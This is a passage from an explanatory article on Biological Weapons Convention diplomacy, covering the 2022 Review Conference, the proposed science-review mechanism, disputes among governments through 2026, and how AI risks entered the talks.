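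China's foreign ministry and Tianjin University also promoted the Guidelines in Geneva, holding a side event on them on 29 November. They held another on 7 December about biosecurity education, which London Metropolitan University, where Shang works, helped convene, according to CBW Events.

### What the conference did with the proposals

The States Parties adopted none of the three measures from the 2020 paper. The code, in the form of the Tianjin Guidelines, came closest to adoption. China and Pakistan submitted a new working paper on the Guidelines, co-sponsored by Brazil and North Macedonia. In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie reports that endorsement had broad support but was removed from the text in an attempt to reach consensus. A proposed database for assistance under Article VII and all references to gender were also removed.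 Guthrie does not say who objected to the Guidelines, or whether anyone disliked their content. Delegations negotiate the whole document as a package, so a popular item can also be dropped because of a dispute about something else.

There were many disputes at the conference. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and was accusing the United States of running military biological programmes there. On the last day, Russia said it could not accept the draft text reviewing the treaty article by article, and the conference president removed it. Guthrie calls the result "consensus by deletion" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023).

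This deletion affected education even apart from the Guidelines. In 2016 the States Parties had used the article-by-article review to encourage training, awareness of the treaty and voluntary codes of conduct. Without that text in 2022, they had nowhere to repeat or strengthen this encouragement. The remaining decisions, in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), do not mention codes, education or training.

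The decisions also don't include the clearinghouse or the workshops, and neither appears in the title of any working paper on UNODA's list. An outside expert's proposal needs a government to sponsor it, and these two probably never had one. The nearest official equivalent to the clearinghouse was SecBio, an international platform for biosafety and biosecurity, which France, Senegal and Togo proposed. The States Parties did not adopt SecBio either. Instead, they decided to develop a mechanism for cooperation under Article X and asked the new Working Group to recommend what form it should take. The mechanism could include a collection of training materials, but the decision does not require one.

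The conference did more to meet the broader requests in the 2021 and 2022 reports. Both teams had called a programme of work for the following years essential, and the conference agreed on one, with annual meetings and up to fifteen days a year for the Working Group. It also assigned science review to the Working Group, with a commitment to develop a mechanism for it. The States Parties renewed the Implementation Support Unit's mandate until 2027 and added one full-time post for the same period, without specifying its duties. They also invited voluntary contributions to the unit, but only for tasks already in its mandate, and did not add a workshop series to those tasks.

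Many governments and organisations had asked for these measures, and neither the Final Document nor Guthrie's account of it attributes any of them to Novossiolova. The Working Group's agenda still allowed some discussion of the proposals that had failed. One item was scientific and technological developments, and the science meetings of 2018 and 2019 had already dealt with codes and education. Another was national implementation, the heading under which the States Parties had encouraged both in 2016. Neither item names codes or education, so a government would have to raise them.

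## The negotiations on a review mechanism and the place of AI

At the Ninth Review Conference in December 2022, the States Parties decided to develop a mechanism to "review and assess" relevant scientific and technological developments and to advise States Parties on them. They asked the Working Group to recommend how, leaving it nearly every question of design. Earlier drafts contained more detail, but according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), delegations removed more and more of it in the conference's last week, trying to reach consensus.

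At first most governments favoured either a small board of selected members or a body open to experts from every state. Over the next two years most accepted a hybrid. By December 2024 the chair had a draft decision to set up both the review mechanism and a mechanism for international cooperation and assistance under Article X. Many delegations wanted a Special Conference to adopt both in 2025. On the second-to-last evening of the December session, Russia halted the plan by presenting its own interpretation of the Working Group's mandate. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, Japan and most of the European Union, submitted a working paper with a different interpretation. But a Special Conference also needs consensus to decide anything, and it never took place.

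### The design in the October 2025 draft

The chair, Brazil's Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, set out a full design for a review mechanism with two standing bodies in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October. Each State Party could nominate one scientific or technical expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of its assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, meeting for six days a year, would then write a report on the same topics with findings and recommendations. The Review Conference would appoint this committee from the states' nominees, who could come from universities, research institutes, the biological industry, and defence or military organisations.

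States Parties could also create a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including experts from outside the two standing bodies, when a subject needed deeper study. All members would serve as individuals rather than government representatives, but they would have to be citizens of States Parties.

The Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could assign specific topics within them. The experts could also propose topics. They would report to the Meeting of States Parties every year, and each Review Conference would get a wider study of what scientific developments mean for the treaty. The mechanism would have no authority over policy. Revill and colleagues had said that States Parties needed to decide early whom a review was for, and under the draft it would be for all of them.

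The States Parties' regular dues would provide most of the money, covering the meetings, the committee members' costs of taking part, and three new posts in the Implementation Support Unit. Temporary groups could also use voluntary contributions. At the August 2025 session, the question of who pays for travel led to a discussion of whether the experts could stay independent if the money came from other sources.

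The sums are small by the standards of arms control. The Implementation Support Unit estimated that a separate working group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year. CBW Events puts that at roughly 30 per cent of the BWC's annual budget, which would make the whole budget about $2 million. Guthrie expects the first phase of the whole package to cost two to three times the current budget. Even that would be a small fraction of what the chemical weapons organisation spends, but many finance ministries try not to increase their contributions to international bodies.

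The draft lists "education and awareness-raising" about the risks and benefits of the life sciences, including voluntary codes of conduct, among the subjects on which the mechanism would advise. Novossiolova, Shang and Dando had argued in 2021 for linking education with science and technology review, although nothing in the draft connects the provision with them. The mechanism would only advise on education. The draft deals with practical work elsewhere, in the proposed education network under Article X and in a paragraph encouraging states to develop codes, bioethics teaching and awareness-raising tools. The draft gives the mechanism no outreach programme. Its experts would deliberate in closed session, and most observers would need the chair's written permission to attend.

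Giving every State Party a seat on the Review Group probably strengthens the case for education. A small board needs a couple of dozen scientists who understand the treaty, but the Review Group could need 189. Many governments would have trouble finding a biologist who can explain what a new technique means for Article I.

The scientific community had asked for more independence than the draft provides. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) called for an independent body of recognised experts, with the flexibility to bring in others as needed. The temporary groups offer some of that flexibility. But States Parties would approve them by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a government objects, so one government could stop a group from forming. Governments would also nominate everyone in the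 two standing bodies. The draft's conflict-of-interest rules and code of conduct for members are meant to compensate for this.

### Where governments disagree

Under the October draft, experts should adopt their reports by consensus and also include minority views. These instructions are hard to reconcile. Scientists use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, while diplomats use it to mean that nobody objects. If the diplomatic meaning prevailed, a single government's nominee could hold up a finding that the other scientists accepted. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that some delegations wanted consensus reports, though many of them would accept a text that set out the experts' differing opinions. Others worried that tight rules would hinder the experts' work.

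Delegations also disagree about how much power to give the annual Meeting of States Parties. Some want it to oversee the mechanism and make decisions between Review Conferences, because otherwise the experts might have to wait up to five years for permission to study something new. Others hold that only the Review Conference can make decisions.

The annual meeting has hardly functioned since 2022. Russia's objections to the arrangements for observers have prevented it from adopting its rules of procedure, so the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings dealt only with formalities. The October design relies on this meeting to appoint the mechanism's chair, assign topics and receive reports. A meeting limited to formalities might appoint a chair, but it could hardly discuss a scientific report.

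A related question is whether the mechanism should continue until a Review Conference ends it, or lapse unless a Review Conference renews it. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out the text under discussion in August 2026, which would have the Review Conference "decide on the renewal of its mandate". Because decisions are made by consensus, one state can end the mechanism by withholding agreement if it needs renewal. If it continues by default, one state can block a decision to end it.

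Iran has tried to narrow the subject matter. In December 2025 it said that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention and so should be outside the BWC. Guthrie objects in CBW Events, with what seems good reason, that if parties to the chemical treaty reasoned the same way, neither treaty would cover work that combines the two fields.

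Support for the Tianjin Guidelines has also weakened. The United States supported endorsing them in 2022, but in December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the following August the United States wanted to delete the sentence about them. By then the draft only "acknowledged" the Guidelines. Iran preferred to "take note" of them, while China pointed out that an earlier text had said "endorse" and refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". Guthrie presents the American reversal as an example of how domestic political change affects positions in Geneva.

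A smaller dispute concerned who the experts should be. Niger proposed that their selection should reflect "equitable geographical representation" as an actual result, not just an aim. Many delegations supported changing the wording to "representation", and only the United States did not join a consensus on the passage.

Some of the hardest disputes have little to do with science. The review mechanism and the cooperation mechanism have become politically linked, so States Parties are unlikely to adopt one without the other. Countries that import biotechnology want to challenge refusals of export licences, and exporting countries want to keep control of those decisions. In August 2026 the United States also opposed letting donors other than States Parties pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. A dispute over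 the fund could therefore delay scientific advice that nearly every government says it wants.

### The missed deadline and the last sessions

The Review Conference had urged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025, and the session of 8–12 December was its last chance to do so. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that failure would probably delay any results until at least 2028. Delegates went through the chair's 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. When the session closed, they had just reached page 21 and had agreed on about half the text. They spent the final day on the cooperation mechanism, and the plenary never reached the review mechanism.

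Guthrie, writing in CBW Events, attributes this to several causes. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, which he thought could show either close attention to the text or a deliberate attempt to use up the time. Iran kept proposing amendments that nobody else had supported in earlier sessions. Many delegations also spent a long time adjusting the wording of paragraphs that were not very controversial. The Meeting of States Parties that followed opened and closed on the same day.

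Delegations agreed on much more of the text in plenary at an extra session in February 2026. At the start of the August session, they refused to confirm some paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent them home early on the first day to "think about if they want to be serious". The talks went better once small groups took over the disputed subjects.

Pakistan led the group on science, which agreed that the Review Group would report to States Parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Delegates also agreed on the composition of the Reporting Committee, on how to replace members who leave, and on wording that allows temporary groups "for a specific time". They did not settle part of the paragraph on appointing the chair and vice-chairs, including a phrase about consensus.

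The Implementation Support Unit calculated that, by the end of that week, delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft either in plenary or informally. This figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because the remaining text included provisions on the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting. The agreement on individual paragraphs is also provisional, so no state has to stand by it if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

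The tenth session, the last under the current mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. In a video message, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked delegates to agree on the report that week so it could go to the 2027 Review Conference, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also asked states to give the new mechanisms enough people and resources. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he listed the lack of a permanent body to assess science among the treaty's weaknesses. Even if the Working Group adopts its report, the Review Conference still has to approve the mechanism, and may reopen the text.

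### How AI entered the discussion

The October 2025 draft refers to "emerging and converging technologies" and does not mention AI. The general wording was partly deliberate. When an earlier text named particular technologies, some delegates asked for "technology-agnostic" language because a list would soon be out of date. Article I already covers a weapon designed with AI, but governments lack a shared way to judge how much AI changes the risk.

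They have nevertheless talked about it more and more. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for biological weapons. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, attended a US side event on the proposal in Geneva that December, but many aspects remained unresolved. Guthrie raised two problems in CBW Events. A shared system might leak any classified information that governments had used to train it, and states might not trust its conclusions if nobody could see how it had reached them. The second problem seems especially serious for verification, because an accused government will want to examine the evidence.

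In August 2026 Meyer opened the session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said that AI and biology together were creating security challenges as well as medical and scientific opportunities, and that governments' understanding might fall behind. In December Guterres similarly said that the new tools made biology's destructive capability more accessible. In the UNIDIR publication *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) puts AI-enabled risks alongside threats to agriculture and materiel, and argues that measures to strengthen the treaty have to cover the full range.

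The InterAcademy Partnership had already tested how a review mechanism might assess AI when it brought together 38 experts from 32 countries in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024. The group was somewhat larger than the proposed Reporting Committee and much smaller than a full Review Group. Its technical findings are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since then. This is a good argument for the yearly reports that delegates agreed on in August 2026, since a five-yearly study of AI would be out of date for most of the time before the next one.

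Under the October design, an assessment of AI would take about a year. If the Meeting of States Parties assigned the topic in December, the Review Group would normally meet within 90 days, the Reporting Committee would hold its two meetings later in the year, and the report would be ready for the next annual meeting. A year is slow for AI, but much faster than waiting for a Review Conference.

Getting the right experts could be harder. The companies that build the most capable AI models hold much of the knowledge about them, but the draft's list of sources for committee members includes the biological industry and not AI companies. A government could still nominate an AI researcher to the Review Group, and a temporary group could invite specialists from industry.

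### Novossiolova's work since 2023

Novossiolova's part in these negotiations is hard to trace. The CBW Events reports mostly cover what governments say, and the side events and statements they describe are not attributed to Novossiolova. A published position by Novossiolova on AI and the treaty is also hard to find.

Novossiolova's published work from this period is on related subjects. A 2024 chapter is about the life science community, and the chapter in Lele's 2025 collection is about the challenges facing the BWC. The 2025 chapter's discussion of present risks covers poisonings and disinformation, not AI. It says that verification is no "silver bullet" and calls for several layers of prevention. This continues the idea of a web of prevention, which Novossiolova had set out with Whitby, Dando and Pearson.

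On that view, a review mechanism would be one more layer, useful mainly because it could help governments keep the other layers up to date. Governments could learn from it, for example, when a new technique had made an export control less effective or when a kind of research needed closer oversight.

Under the October draft, nominees to the Review Group should have expertise in a relevant scientific or technical field, so Novossiolova, whose doctorate is in international politics, would not necessarily get a seat. A temporary group on education or codes of conduct would be a more likely place for someone with that background, if States Parties ever agreed to set one up.
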